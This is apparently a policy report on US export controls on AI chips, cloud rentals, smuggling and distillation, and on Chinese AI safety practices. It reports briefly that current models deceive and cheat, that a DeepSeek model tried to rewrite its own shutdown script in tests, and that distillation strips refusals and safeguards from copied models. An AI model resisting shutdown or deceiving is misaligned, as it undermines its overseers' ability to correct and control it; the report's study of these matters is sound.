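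Anthropic has an interest in this argument because it sells no chips and competes with cheaper Chinese models, but its evidence on compute is strong. It cites a projection that Huawei would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, measured by total processing performance, and 2% in 2027. Executives at leading Chinese AI companies also say that a lack of chips holds them back. They may be exaggerating to get more chips, but the licence applications for 3.4 million chips suggest that the demand is real, even if some were speculative.

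Anthropic says much less about how the United States would use a long lead. It warns that a close race would put companies under pressure to skip precautions, and says a long lead would give democracies "breathing room" to set rules. But its successful scenario is mostly about exports, economic growth and cyber defence, and includes no company delaying a model for testing or government requiring such a delay.

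In his September essay, Amodei argues that a pause would have made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models deceive, cheat and attack computers, so researchers can learn from them. If he is right, an extra month would help safety more now than it would have when the controls began.

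### How large is the lead?

To say how many months China is behind, an evaluator needs a common scale for models of different ages. CAISI (2026) adapted one from school examinations, treating each model as a student with ability θ and each task as a question with difficulty δ. It assumes that the chance of success depends only on the difference between them, so p = σ(θ − δ), where σ is a curve that turns any number into a probability. CAISI then estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results and converts the abilities into points. Each additional 200 points roughly triples a model's odds of solving a task.

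In CAISI's tests in the spring of 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would therefore succeed about 93% of the time. The best American model had reached DeepSeek's level about eight months earlier.

DeepSeek's own results put the same model only about two months behind. The difference comes mainly from the choice of tests. CAISI fixed its list before it saw any results and included tasks that developers could not have trained on. DeepSeek's model nearly matched GPT-5.5 in mathematics contests, but scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% at rewriting software in another programming language. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* objected that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and pointed out that an independent index from the testing company Artificial Analysis showed a steady gap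 where CAISI's showed a widening one. This is a good reason to doubt that the gap is widening, though not necessarily to doubt the estimate of eight months.

Others have measured the gap in different ways. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) applied the same method to a newer model by Zhipu, now called Z.ai. Clark's *Import AI 465* (2026) reported that the UK's AI Security Institute compared open-weight and closed models on 70 narrow hacking tests. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a general index. The financial research firm Bloomberg Intelligence used scores from LiveBench, a public set of questions and puzzles, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026).

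| Source | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, overall | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models, overall | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models, hacking | About 4 months |
| UK institute, in Clark, July 2026 | Leading open-weight and closed models, hacking | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in most of 2025 |
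| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Best Chinese and best American models, overall | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | Best open-weight and best closed models, overall | 4 months on average |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, in The Business Times, October 2026 | Best Chinese and best American scores on LiveBench | 3% |

The 3% gap, between scores of 81.1 and 83.4, does not show that China has almost caught up, because even a small gap in scores can take a long time to close. Only three of the top 15 models on the same list were Chinese.

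Estimates of the American lead also depend on their timing, since the lead looks smallest just after a Chinese release and largest just after an American one. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat the leading American models on one kind of coding test. A week later, the British and American institutes found it far behind in hacking. By September, Kimi K3 had fallen from third to ninth place on the Artificial Analysis index, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). In November, after the index had changed its method, the best Chinese model scored 47 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. Tom's Hardware suggested that the gap could grow to nine months.

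Four years of controls on chip sales have not clearly lengthened the US lead. They may have kept it from shrinking, which would be an achievement given how much China has invested, but nobody can observe what would have happened without them. Supporters argue that the controls would have done more if Chinese developers had not found ways around them.

### Smuggled chips

In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro, one of them a co-founder, over an alleged scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of American technology to China, including servers full of Nvidia's AI chips. If the allegation is true, the scheme was worth about a seventh of what Alibaba planned to spend on AI in a year.

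Smugglers send servers to China as freight, through third countries and intermediary companies. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said for years that there was no evidence of smuggling, and once remarked that one of Nvidia's systems weighed nearly two tons and would not fit into a backpack. Because of the smuggling, an American rule of November 2026 requires licences for exports to five more countries, including Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. The rule also limits how much computing power foreign data centres can rent to Chinese companies.

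Business Standard reports that Nvidia has developed software that can indicate which country a chip is in, and offers it to customers as an option. The company opposes a bill that would make such checks compulsory. That position is awkward because Nvidia has played down smuggling, and location checks would be one of the better ways to find out how common it is.

### Copied answers

Chinese developers can also catch up through distillation, which means training their own models on the outputs of American ones. To collect those outputs, they open thousands of accounts under false names. This gives them some of the benefit of American research without paying for it. They still need chips for the training, so export controls make distillation harder too.

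In September 2026 the FBI and two other American security agencies accused Chinese developers of aggressively distilling American models, which means training their own models on the American models' answers. Several leading Chinese companies deny relying on distillation. The White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model, and The Decoder saw Kimi K3's poor hacking results as support for such claims. This is plausible because American models refuse many hacking requests, so a model trained on their answers would learn little about hacking. But a shortage of chips could explain the results just as well.

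ChinaTalk's estimates imply that following American work saves China about seven months. Some of that saving comes from distillation, but Chinese developers also adopt methods that American companies have already shown to work, buy similar training material more cheaply, and pick up ideas from published research and gossip. Blocking the fake accounts used for distillation would therefore eliminate only part of the saving. American companies have begun blocking these accounts and also hide more of their models' step-by-step reasoning, which is especially useful for distillation.

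Distillation can also copy a model's abilities without its safeguards. American companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and they often run separate software that screens what users ask. Distillation does not copy the screening software, and the copier can leave refusals out of the training data. If the new model is open-weight, users can alter its parameters to remove any remaining refusals.

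CAISI found that GLM-5.2 never refused to help in ten tasks that involved turning a software flaw into a working attack. The model also answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models but less often than other Chinese models. These results show that a near-frontier model without strong safeguards was free to download about half a year after American companies reached the same level, though they do not show that Zhipu copied an American model. The UK's institute warned that the hacking abilities of open-weight models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

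### Has anyone spent a lead on safety?

The best example is from April 2026, when Anthropic gave Mythos Preview, its unusually capable hacking model, to selected partners so that they could repair their software before others could attack it. Anthropic reported that Firefox's makers then fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025.

The lead over China made this head start more valuable. In July, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covered Kimi K3, then the strongest Chinese model that the two institutes had tested for hacking. Given 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never ran its own code on the target, while the best American models did so for about 20 of the flaws. Defenders therefore had at least three months in which no Chinese developer had released an equivalent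 of Mythos Preview. But they did not have much longer before weaker attacks became possible, because Kimi K3 took over a small, poorly defended test network unaided in one attempt out of ten.

Anthropic's six-week training delay in November is another example. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay, and that it would last longer if Anthropic was not satisfied by January. Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse, and it now waits 14 days before letting a new frontier model help with research on future ones. This is closer to what the theory predicts, since a company that was ahead chose to slow down before anything forced it to. But part of the six weeks will go towards protecting the new model from theft, which protects Anthropic's lead as well as the public.

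Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, said that Anthropic had given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" at many points. Mowshowitz agrees that the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but says that at other times it does not, and that in some cases it had little choice. The lead Anthropic gave up was also over other American companies, and chip controls do not protect it from them. Google, for example, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

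There is less evidence about governments. *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (Axios, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration was still debating how to release two new Anthropic models, over safety and national security concerns, when GLM-5.2 appeared and impressed Silicon Valley. Officials were evidently willing to take time over a release even with a Chinese competitor close behind. But Axios also described infighting in Washington that slowed preparations for AI-driven cyberattacks, so some of that time may have been wasted.

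When Kimi K3 seemed to close the gap in July, David Sacks argued that the United States could not risk slowing AI down with excessive regulation, as NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reported. By September Kimi K3 had fallen in the rankings and the US lead was larger, but Trump also rejected a slowdown, in order to keep that lead. No government appears to have used a lead to slow AI development, so the part of the argument for controls that depends on a lead buying time for safety rests mostly on what a few companies have chosen to do.

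### Do controls speed up China's chip industry?

In *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a mid-2025 essay in The Cairo Review, technology analyst Paul Triolo argues that chip controls have cost the industry hundreds of billions of dollars and provoked China into restricting its exports of critical minerals. He predicts that the controls will slow Chinese developers only for a while, because Huawei and its suppliers will gradually fill the gap. Nvidia's Huang made a related argument that the world's AI should run on American technology. A Chinese company that cannot buy Nvidia's chips has to buy Huawei's, and its engineers then learn to write software for them.

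Triolo and Huang are largely right about demand. Nvidia has lost most of its old share of the Chinese market, and DeepSeek is adapting its software to run on Huawei's chips. Anthropic points out that Beijing set up its big chip programmes years before the controls, so the controls did not create its ambition. But Chinese companies kept buying from Nvidia despite those programmes. The controls gave Huawei customers it had been unable to win by itself, although Beijing's pressure on buyers also helped.

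So far, the evidence on supply goes against their argument. One forecast for 2025 was that SMIC would make only 200,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910B chips, while American companies planned to install over 14 million AI processors that year. That forecast assumed that SMIC's output would not grow, so it may have been too low. But the later projection still shows Huawei falling from 4% of Nvidia's computing power to 2%, because even if Huawei improves every year, Nvidia is growing faster.

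Some of Huawei's earlier progress also relied on foreign chips. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, wrote in December 2025 that Huawei had used shell companies to obtain chips illegally from Taiwanese and Korean suppliers. He expected its next chip, made entirely in China, to be a step backwards, according to The Straits Times' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump's decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips*. Moolenaar strongly supports controls, but his account fits SMIC's continuing trouble with yields and efficiency.

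Nvidia proposed selling good American chips to China to reduce demand for Chinese ones, and the H200 decision tested that idea. Beijing discouraged its companies from buying the H200, and hardly any chips arrived. If the idea were right, Beijing should have had trouble keeping its companies away from them. Chinese officials have good reason not to depend on Washington's next decision, because they have seen it ban, allow and tax the same company's products within a single year. Removing the controls now would probably not undo whatever push they gave to China's chip industry.

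If chip limits lead China to build a strong chip industry by the mid-2030s, how much that matters depends on when the most dangerous AI arrives. Anthropic expects transformative systems by 2028, when Huawei will probably still be far behind. China's chip industry would then become strong only after the critical period. If such systems take until the mid-2030s, the United States may have used up its leverage too early. Triolo argues that an early arrival could instead weaken the case for controls. He writes that some supporters admit controls could take a decade to produce a clear advantage, and AGI may come sooner than that. However, the United States already has a large advantage in compute, at least.

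### Do controls make cooperation harder?

Triolo's other main objection is that no worldwide safety rules can work without China, and that controls drive it away. As an example, he points to US blacklists, which include several leading Chinese AI organisations and make it harder for them to attend international conferences. None of the leading Chinese AI companies came to a 2025 meeting in Singapore that set priorities for safety research, though they may have had other reasons to stay away.

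Controls also affect how China interprets American safety proposals. Amodei's plan to slow AI down includes tighter limits on chips, so a Chinese official could easily conclude that the safety part is a pretext, as the commentators in Global Times seem to have done. Triolo also quotes Amodei's own 2017 warning that a race with China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes".

Anthropic believes the opposite, that China will negotiate more seriously if it is well behind. One recent piece of evidence is the hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which the White House announced when Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026. The ban on Nvidia's best chips was still in force, so controls do not rule out every kind of cooperation. But Washington had already relaxed its policy on the H200, and the hotline could have resulted from better relations rather than pressure.

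The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* applies the model of Roussel and colleagues to Amodei's plan and concludes that a laggard stops racing when it becomes more afraid of catastrophe, not when it runs short of chips. This conclusion is too simple because the size of the lead also matters in the model, and a country with no hope of overtaking has less reason to try. Still, a chip shortage gives Chinese leaders no new reason to fear uncontrolled AI. Evidence about accidents such as the attack on Hugging Face might give them one, and the United States could share much of that evidence without selling China any chips.

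## What changes when Chinese companies rent chips through the cloud?

A Chinese company that cannot buy Nvidia's best chips can still rent them in another country, and until November 2026 the United States did little to stop this. Rented chips supplied perhaps a fifth to a quarter of China's AI compute in 2026. A new American rule requires a licence for most large rentals. The rule will probably slow some Chinese developers, but it could also lead them to stop using machines that outsiders can monitor and switch off.

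### Training a model in Malaysia

The chips are most often in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. One company owns the building and supplies the power and cooling, and a cloud company fills it with servers containing Nvidia chips. A Chinese developer leases thousands of these chips, sometimes for years. Its engineers in China send their software and training data over the internet, then start the training run and monitor it. When it ends, they download the model's parameters, and the chips stay in Malaysia.

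Rented chips are especially useful for large training runs because they are in much bigger clusters than most Chinese-made chips, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. It cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, which found signs that four Chinese developers had trained six leading models on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which they could only have rented or smuggled.

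### Why renting was legal

Export rules apply to goods, software and technology sent abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which writes the rules, used to advise that they did not cover selling computing capacity because the provider ships nothing to the user, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). In October 2023, the bureau began requiring licences for advanced chips going to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China. It did not state whether a chip in Malaysia was "for" the Chinese company that rented it, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), and companies generally acted as if it was not.

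The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have made it much harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips through the cloud. The rule, published as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), required licences for advanced chips worldwide, sorted countries into tiers and limited how many chips many of them could receive. It also restricted exports of the strongest closed models' parameters. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, the administration's guidance that month treated training a model for a Chinese company as a "red flag" that the work might support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Training ordinary commercial models for Chinese companies remained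 possible.

The decision not to enforce the rule let an existing practice grow. The analyst Dylan Patel said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that ByteDance, TikTok's owner, was already a top customer of Oracle and Google in January 2025. He also said Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data centre capacity in a few years, roughly as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024.

The bureau now claims that some of these rentals were illegal all along. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes the bureau's new reading of the 2023 wording, under which the requirement covers any data centre where a Chinese company remotely uses more than half of the compute. The bureau wants companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Its new reading is hard to reconcile with its earlier advice. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS clarifies export licensing requirement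 for advanced computing items* (2026) reports that as recently as May 2026, the bureau told genuine data centre operators that they did not have to stop using chips they already had.

### How much of China's compute is rented

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated in October 2026 that remote access supplied 24% of China's AI compute and smuggling another 22%, according to a Wall Street Journal report in Mint. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports that the institute counted chips made in China, legal imports, smuggled chips and capacity rented abroad, all in Nvidia H100 equivalents. The total was 4.6 million, including about one million rented. (These rounded figures give a rented share of 22%, not 24%.) The institute expected rented capacity to reach 2.8 million out of 8.8 million in 2027, or almost a third, but it made that forecast before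 the new rule.

The estimate is uncertain because smugglers hide what they do and cloud companies seldom publish their customer lists. A mistake about one source also changes the share of every other. If China had smuggled more chips than the institute thought, the rented share would be smaller. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* put remote access at more than a third of China's compute in April 2026, but gave its total with confidence only to within a factor of ten. In November, ChinaTalk used a new model and put the share at about a fifth. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) calculated that even a modest share of American cloud capacity could be adding over 60% to China's compute, in which case remote access would supply more than 37% of the total.

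There is better evidence that Chinese companies rent a large amount of compute. Epoch AI tracks individual data centres, and by ChinaTalk's count the sites in Johor and nearby Batam whose tenants are probably Chinese added the equivalent of about 700,000 H100s between January and October 2026. ChinaTalk also estimates that rented chips make up a third of the compute China can use to train its most advanced models, equivalent to about 1.2 million H100s. That is roughly what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025.

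### The rule of November 2026

The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States that gives companies from China, or about two dozen other restricted countries and territories, access to chips with a combined total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12 million. A company counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent has its head office in China, so using a subsidiary in Singapore does not avoid the rule. Splitting the chips between several sites that work as one does not avoid it either.

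An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. With the threshold at 12 million TPP, a Chinese company can use up to 757 H100s without triggering the requirement. For Nvidia's newer B300, which has a TPP of about 54,000 according to National Law Review, the limit is 222 chips. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let most customers buy 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, or about 1,700 H100s.

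Few developers publish how many chips they used for their latest models, but 757 H100s are far too few to train a current frontier model. ChinaTalk's estimate of China's frontier compute counts only clusters of more than 2,000 chips. According to Epoch AI, xAI had the equivalent of roughly 660,000 H100s at the end of 2025. A training run that took three months on 100,000 H100s would take about 33 years on 757. Large deployments of finished models would also exceed the limit, but smaller developers could still use 757 H100s to run experiments or adapt an existing model.

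Data centres that were already renting out a "significant volume" of compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, and applying by then is not enough, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026). The rule does not define "significant volume", and it's unclear whether a data centre must add together the compute it rents to separate Chinese customers. If it doesn't have to, one site could rent 757 H100s to each of ten unrelated Chinese companies.

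The rule also makes chip sellers responsible for finding out who will use the chips. A seller must find out how the data centre checks its customers, including whether anyone in China owns or controls them. If the data centre does not provide this information, the law presumes that the seller knew of a prohibited use, unless the seller resolves the doubt before the sale. The checks extend to a customer's own customers. For example, a data centre may need a licence to rent chips to a Japanese company that uses them to train a model for a Chinese company.

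Sellers now need a licence to ship advanced chips to any customer in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the customer has its head office in the United States and the seller reports the shipments every month. American officials chose these countries because they think smugglers are particularly likely to send chips through them. When officials judge licence applications, they will consider how well each country enforces export controls and cooperates with Washington, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

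The most important exemption is for "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products or videos that a shop or social network shows its users. A data centre needs no licence if it provides compute only for such systems and the supplier reports the arrangement. Systems that generate text, images or software do not qualify. But Alibaba and ByteDance run shops and video feeds and also train advanced models, often on the same kind of chip. DayOne, which runs the two largest Johor sites, gets 69% of its revenue from a company that has a short-video platform and that ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance. If officials accept such a company's description of its own work, much of the rented compute could escape the rule. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the rule's text is also inconsistent, because under its introduction data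 centres serving recommender systems will need a licence after 90 days.

As written, the rule also does not stop a Chinese company from renting chips in the United States, because those chips have not left the country. ChinaTalk expects officials to close this gap.

It's also unclear whether the bureau has the legal power to do all this. It had asked Congress for a Remote Access Security Act, which suggests it thought it needed a new law. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026 (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*), but it has not become law. A data centre that loses its main customer would have a good reason to challenge the rule in court.

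### How much the rule could slow China

ChinaTalk estimates that every ten percentage points of China's rented compute that the rule stops would delay China's frontier compute by a little over a month by the end of 2028. The six-month delay in its headline would therefore require the rule to stop roughly half of the rented compute. Exemptions, approved licences and evasion could all shorten the delay. ChinaTalk expects Chinese models to be delayed less than compute, because Chinese developers can still learn from American work.

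Some developers will suffer more than others. Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on data centres abroad, while others mix Nvidia chips with domestic ones, Paul Triolo said in Lin Feng's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations thought the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas compute. Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.5, is late, and one source expected the rule to push it into 2027. But the rule probably doesn't explain the whole delay, because Zhipu had planned to release the model in November and the rule took effect only on the 19th.

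Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the American lead to widen at first, but he thinks the switch to domestic chips could leave China less exposed to foreign restrictions later. Chip sales involve the same trade-off, but it may arrive sooner with rentals because a cloud provider can end a rental in a day, while chips already sold keep running after a ban on new sales.

### Who can switch the chips off

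Once Nvidia has sold a chip, it has little control over what the buyer does with it. A cloud company knows which customer is using each of its chips and for how long, and it can cut that customer off. In early November 2026, Oracle cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent after American officials raised concerns.

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, shows why control over rented chips depends on the cloud provider. It rented chips in Southeast Asia to Chinese companies, according to the Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026), and reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of chips from Nvidia. Authorities have spent more than two years investigating whether it diverted some of them to China, Business Standard reports. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, and the US government blacklisted it in November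 2026. Those steps keep Megaspeed from getting new chips, but Nvidia cannot switch off the ones Megaspeed already has. Megaspeed could have cut off a Chinese customer at any time, but it had no commercial reason to.

Cloud providers also have a limited view of what their customers are doing. A provider can see that a customer has run 20,000 chips at full power for two months, which looks like a large training run, but it usually cannot tell whether the model is dangerous or whether the developer has tested it. Once the developer has downloaded the model, the provider cannot recover it by cutting off access to the chips.

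### The case for closing the cloud

The main safety argument for the rule, as for limits on chip sales, is that it lengthens the American lead. 80,000 Hours adds that Chinese developers could not keep up without American help, so the United States has more room to slow down than people in Washington assume. Rented chips are a large part of that help. If the rule removes them, there is less reason to think China would immediately overtake the United States if it slowed down.

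But other companies could still rent these chips. Operators in Southeast Asia want American tenants to replace the Chinese ones and may have to cut prices to attract them, according to Mint. American developers are short of space for data centres at home, so the rule could speed them up while it slows their Chinese rivals. That would widen the American lead without slowing the race overall, and the extra compute would help with safety only if American developers used some of it for safety work.

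### The case for keeping it open

Renting chips to Chinese developers through the cloud gives governments outside China one of their few ways to apply safety rules to those developers. A government could require a cloud company to report very large training runs, or to refuse them unless the developer had tested its earlier models for dangerous abilities. It could also order the company to stop a run after a serious incident. If Chinese developers move to Huawei's chips at home, or to smuggled Nvidia ones, the United States and its partners lose that option.

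If the United States blocked these rentals, it would also lose information. A rental leaves a contract, payments and usage records, while smugglers try to leave no records. In December 2025, an American official went to a warehouse in Southeast Asia to check on a company's Nvidia servers and was shown dummies with stickers peeled from the real ones, according to an indictment that Mint describes. People in the industry expect some small cloud companies that lose their Chinese customers to smuggle their chips into China instead. That would be the worst outcome for oversight, because the chips would do the same work but nobody outside China could see or stop it.

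Monitoring also matters for any pause. In Gan's two-country model, a pause lasts longer when monitoring is cheaper. A few large sites in Johor would be easier to monitor than an unknown number inside China. But even on the highest of these estimates, rented compute is at most two fifths of China's total, so watching Johor could not prove that China had paused. It might at most show that particular companies were not using those sites for large training runs.

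For now, the case for closing the cloud to Chinese companies is somewhat stronger, because hardly anyone was using rentals for safety oversight. The United States did not require cloud companies to check who their customers were, and ChinaTalk complained in April that this left far too much guesswork in its estimates. The new rule introduces those checks. But if officials then refuse almost every licence, Chinese developers will leave the market, and officials will learn little about them from the checks.

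Licences with safety conditions could avoid some of this loss. Officials will consider applications case by case, and the rule sets no specific criteria for data centres with Chinese tenants, so they could approve a rental on condition that the tenant reports its largest training runs and lets an outside group test the model before release. Chinese developers might refuse to give a rival government information about their work. Data centres also already expect licences to be hard to get. Even a few acceptances would be useful evidence that some Chinese companies will be more open in exchange for compute.

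### The contest for Southeast Asia and the Gulf

Companies have invested more than $30 billion in data centres in Malaysia and neighbouring countries, much of it to serve Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. One researcher in Singapore told the Wall Street Journal that only American companies have enough demand to replace these Chinese customers. Some operators had written contracts that let them cut off Chinese customers if American rules changed. Aolani, a Singaporean cloud company whose major customers include ByteDance, wants American companies to make up at least 70% of its clients by mid-2027.

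The rule also favours American cloud companies over Chinese and local ones. In the five countries, an American company needs no licence for new chips as long as the seller files monthly reports, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one and wait. ByteDance and Alibaba asked to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, but the Commerce Department returned the applications without a decision. Those chips would have added about as much compute as China now rents abroad.

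Chinese cloud companies could offer Huawei's chips instead, but Huawei cannot make enough of them, and the US government discourages their use. In May 2025 it issued guidance warning that using Huawei's Ascend chips "risks violating" US export rules. A data centre in Kuala Lumpur that installed them could therefore endanger its supply of Nvidia chips.

The US government has more direct control over who gets chips in the Gulf. It extended its restrictions to parts of the Middle East in 2023, and the new rule requires licences for the United Arab Emirates unless everyone involved in a sale is on an approved list. Gulf companies also do business in Southeast Asia. The day after the rule took effect, the Malaysian arm of Damac, a Dubai data centre operator, gave up its deposit on a $49 million land purchase it had announced four days earlier. Damac supplies Alibaba with infrastructure for Nvidia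 computing, according to one person familiar with the matter.

The American conditions in both regions cover ownership, military use and smuggling. They do not require tenants, whether American or Chinese, to test their models or report accidents. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule set security conditions for approved data centres, and its limits on exporting model parameters might have made theft harder, but it did not require safety tests either. There is little public evidence that Chinese cloud companies attach safety conditions to their services abroad.

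The host countries could set their own conditions. Malaysia's trade minister announced in November that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA (2026). With those figures, the government could estimate how large a training run each site could support. It would be riskier for Malaysia to impose safety rules alone, because a developer that disliked them could rent in Thailand or Brazil. The United States has more influence because all these countries want Nvidia's chips. It has already used that influence to make sellers check who owns a data centre's customers.

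## How does the rivalry affect safety work in China?

If the United States slowed down, more would depend on how carefully Chinese developers test their models. These developers publish much more about their models' capabilities than about their models' safety, although several became more cautious about hacking in the second half of 2026. Competition gives them a strong reason to release models openly, and nobody can undo an open release. There is weaker evidence that competition deprives Chinese safety research of resources or silences people who argue for guardrails.

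### What Chinese companies publish

*GLM-5.3*, Z.ai's model card for its leading model of August 2026, gives results on 16 benchmarks. Three measure hacking, and none measures whether the model refuses dangerous requests or resists human control. The card reports that the model solved 130 of the 869 tasks in a hacking test within six hours, while its predecessor solved 39. Z.ai wrote that this ability had developed "faster than we expected", but the company had also trained the model on practice hacking tasks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

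Z.ai did more before the release than the card suggests. It held back the weights (the model's parameters) for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, and it gave selected security partners early access. Then it let anyone download the weights. Organisations must register with OpenAI or Anthropic before using either company's strongest hacking models, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes that arrangement as permanent. A two-week delay gives defenders time to repair some flaws, but hackers can use a downloaded model for years afterwards.

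Moonshot removed hacking-related material from the training data and practice tasks for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, against 90.5% for a similar version without these precautions, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. It still beat its predecessor, so the filtering slowed the growth of the ability without stopping it. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent also reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model, and that Alibaba released its newest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. Alibaba may have had a commercial motive, since it is easier to charge for a model that nobody can download.

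The overall record is poor. The research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety results for only about 31 (3.6%) of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies, according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno's *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* (2026). Many of the 857 may be minor variants that hardly need separate reports, and the count excludes tests that companies keep private. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* also found in October 2025 that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled the Seoul commitments, which are international promises on severe AI risks, though compliance was patchy in other countries too.

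The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credited five companies, all American, with publishing fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached. The difference between American and Chinese companies may therefore have as much to do with what the law requires them to publish as with how much their engineers care about safety.

### DeepSeek's rules for open release

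On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on severe risks. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In each area, DeepSeek compares a new model with the strongest open-weight model available and with the leading closed models, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). The result determines what must happen before an open release:

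- **L1**, weaker than the best open-weight model: DeepSeek can release the weights under its standard procedures.
- **L2**, at least as strong as the best open-weight model but weaker than the leading closed ones: DeepSeek must analyse how close the model is to its "red lines", reduce the risks and get approval from its ethics committee.
- **L3**, as strong as the leading closed models or stronger: DeepSeek keeps the weights private unless it can document a safety margin below the red lines.

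DeepSeek runs filters around the models on its own website, but people who download the weights do not get those filters. It therefore promises to test models without the filters before any open release, as TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) also reports. About a week earlier, Concordia AI had found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the filters and 12% with them.

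DeepSeek's tests cover what a model can do, what it tends to do and whether the precautions work. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the company can pause the release or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

Because the levels depend on what rivals have released, competition can loosen the rules. For example, if the best open-weight model scores 60 for hacking and the best closed model scores 80, a new DeepSeek model that scores 70 is L2. If Alibaba then releases an open model that scores 75, DeepSeek's model drops to L1 and no longer needs the committee's approval, although it is just as useful to a hacker as before. This is reasonable in that the hacker could now use Alibaba's model instead. But if every company reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard, which is also the weakness of OpenAI's clause on rivals.

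Moonshot's principle may be looser still. The company aims not to release open weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability", which seems to allow releasing an open model that matches the best closed ones at hacking. Once people have downloaded such a model, Moonshot cannot cut off those who abuse it, as Anthropic can with its customers.

DeepSeek's policy sets no numerical limits, relies on expert judgement and does not promise to publish the company's full analyses. The American frameworks have some of the same faults. The Future of Life Institute complains that they sometimes lack numerical thresholds and independent audits. DeepSeek's policy is days old, and it will mean little until the company has to decide whether to hold back a model it wants to release.

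### What the Chinese state requires

China has the world's most extensive and detailed AI regulations, according to *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026). They include compulsory registration and testing of models. The early rules were mainly about information, because officials did not want chatbots to get around the country's censorship. Regulators have since used the same tools for labels on AI-generated content and for companion chatbots, and are starting to apply them to AI agents.

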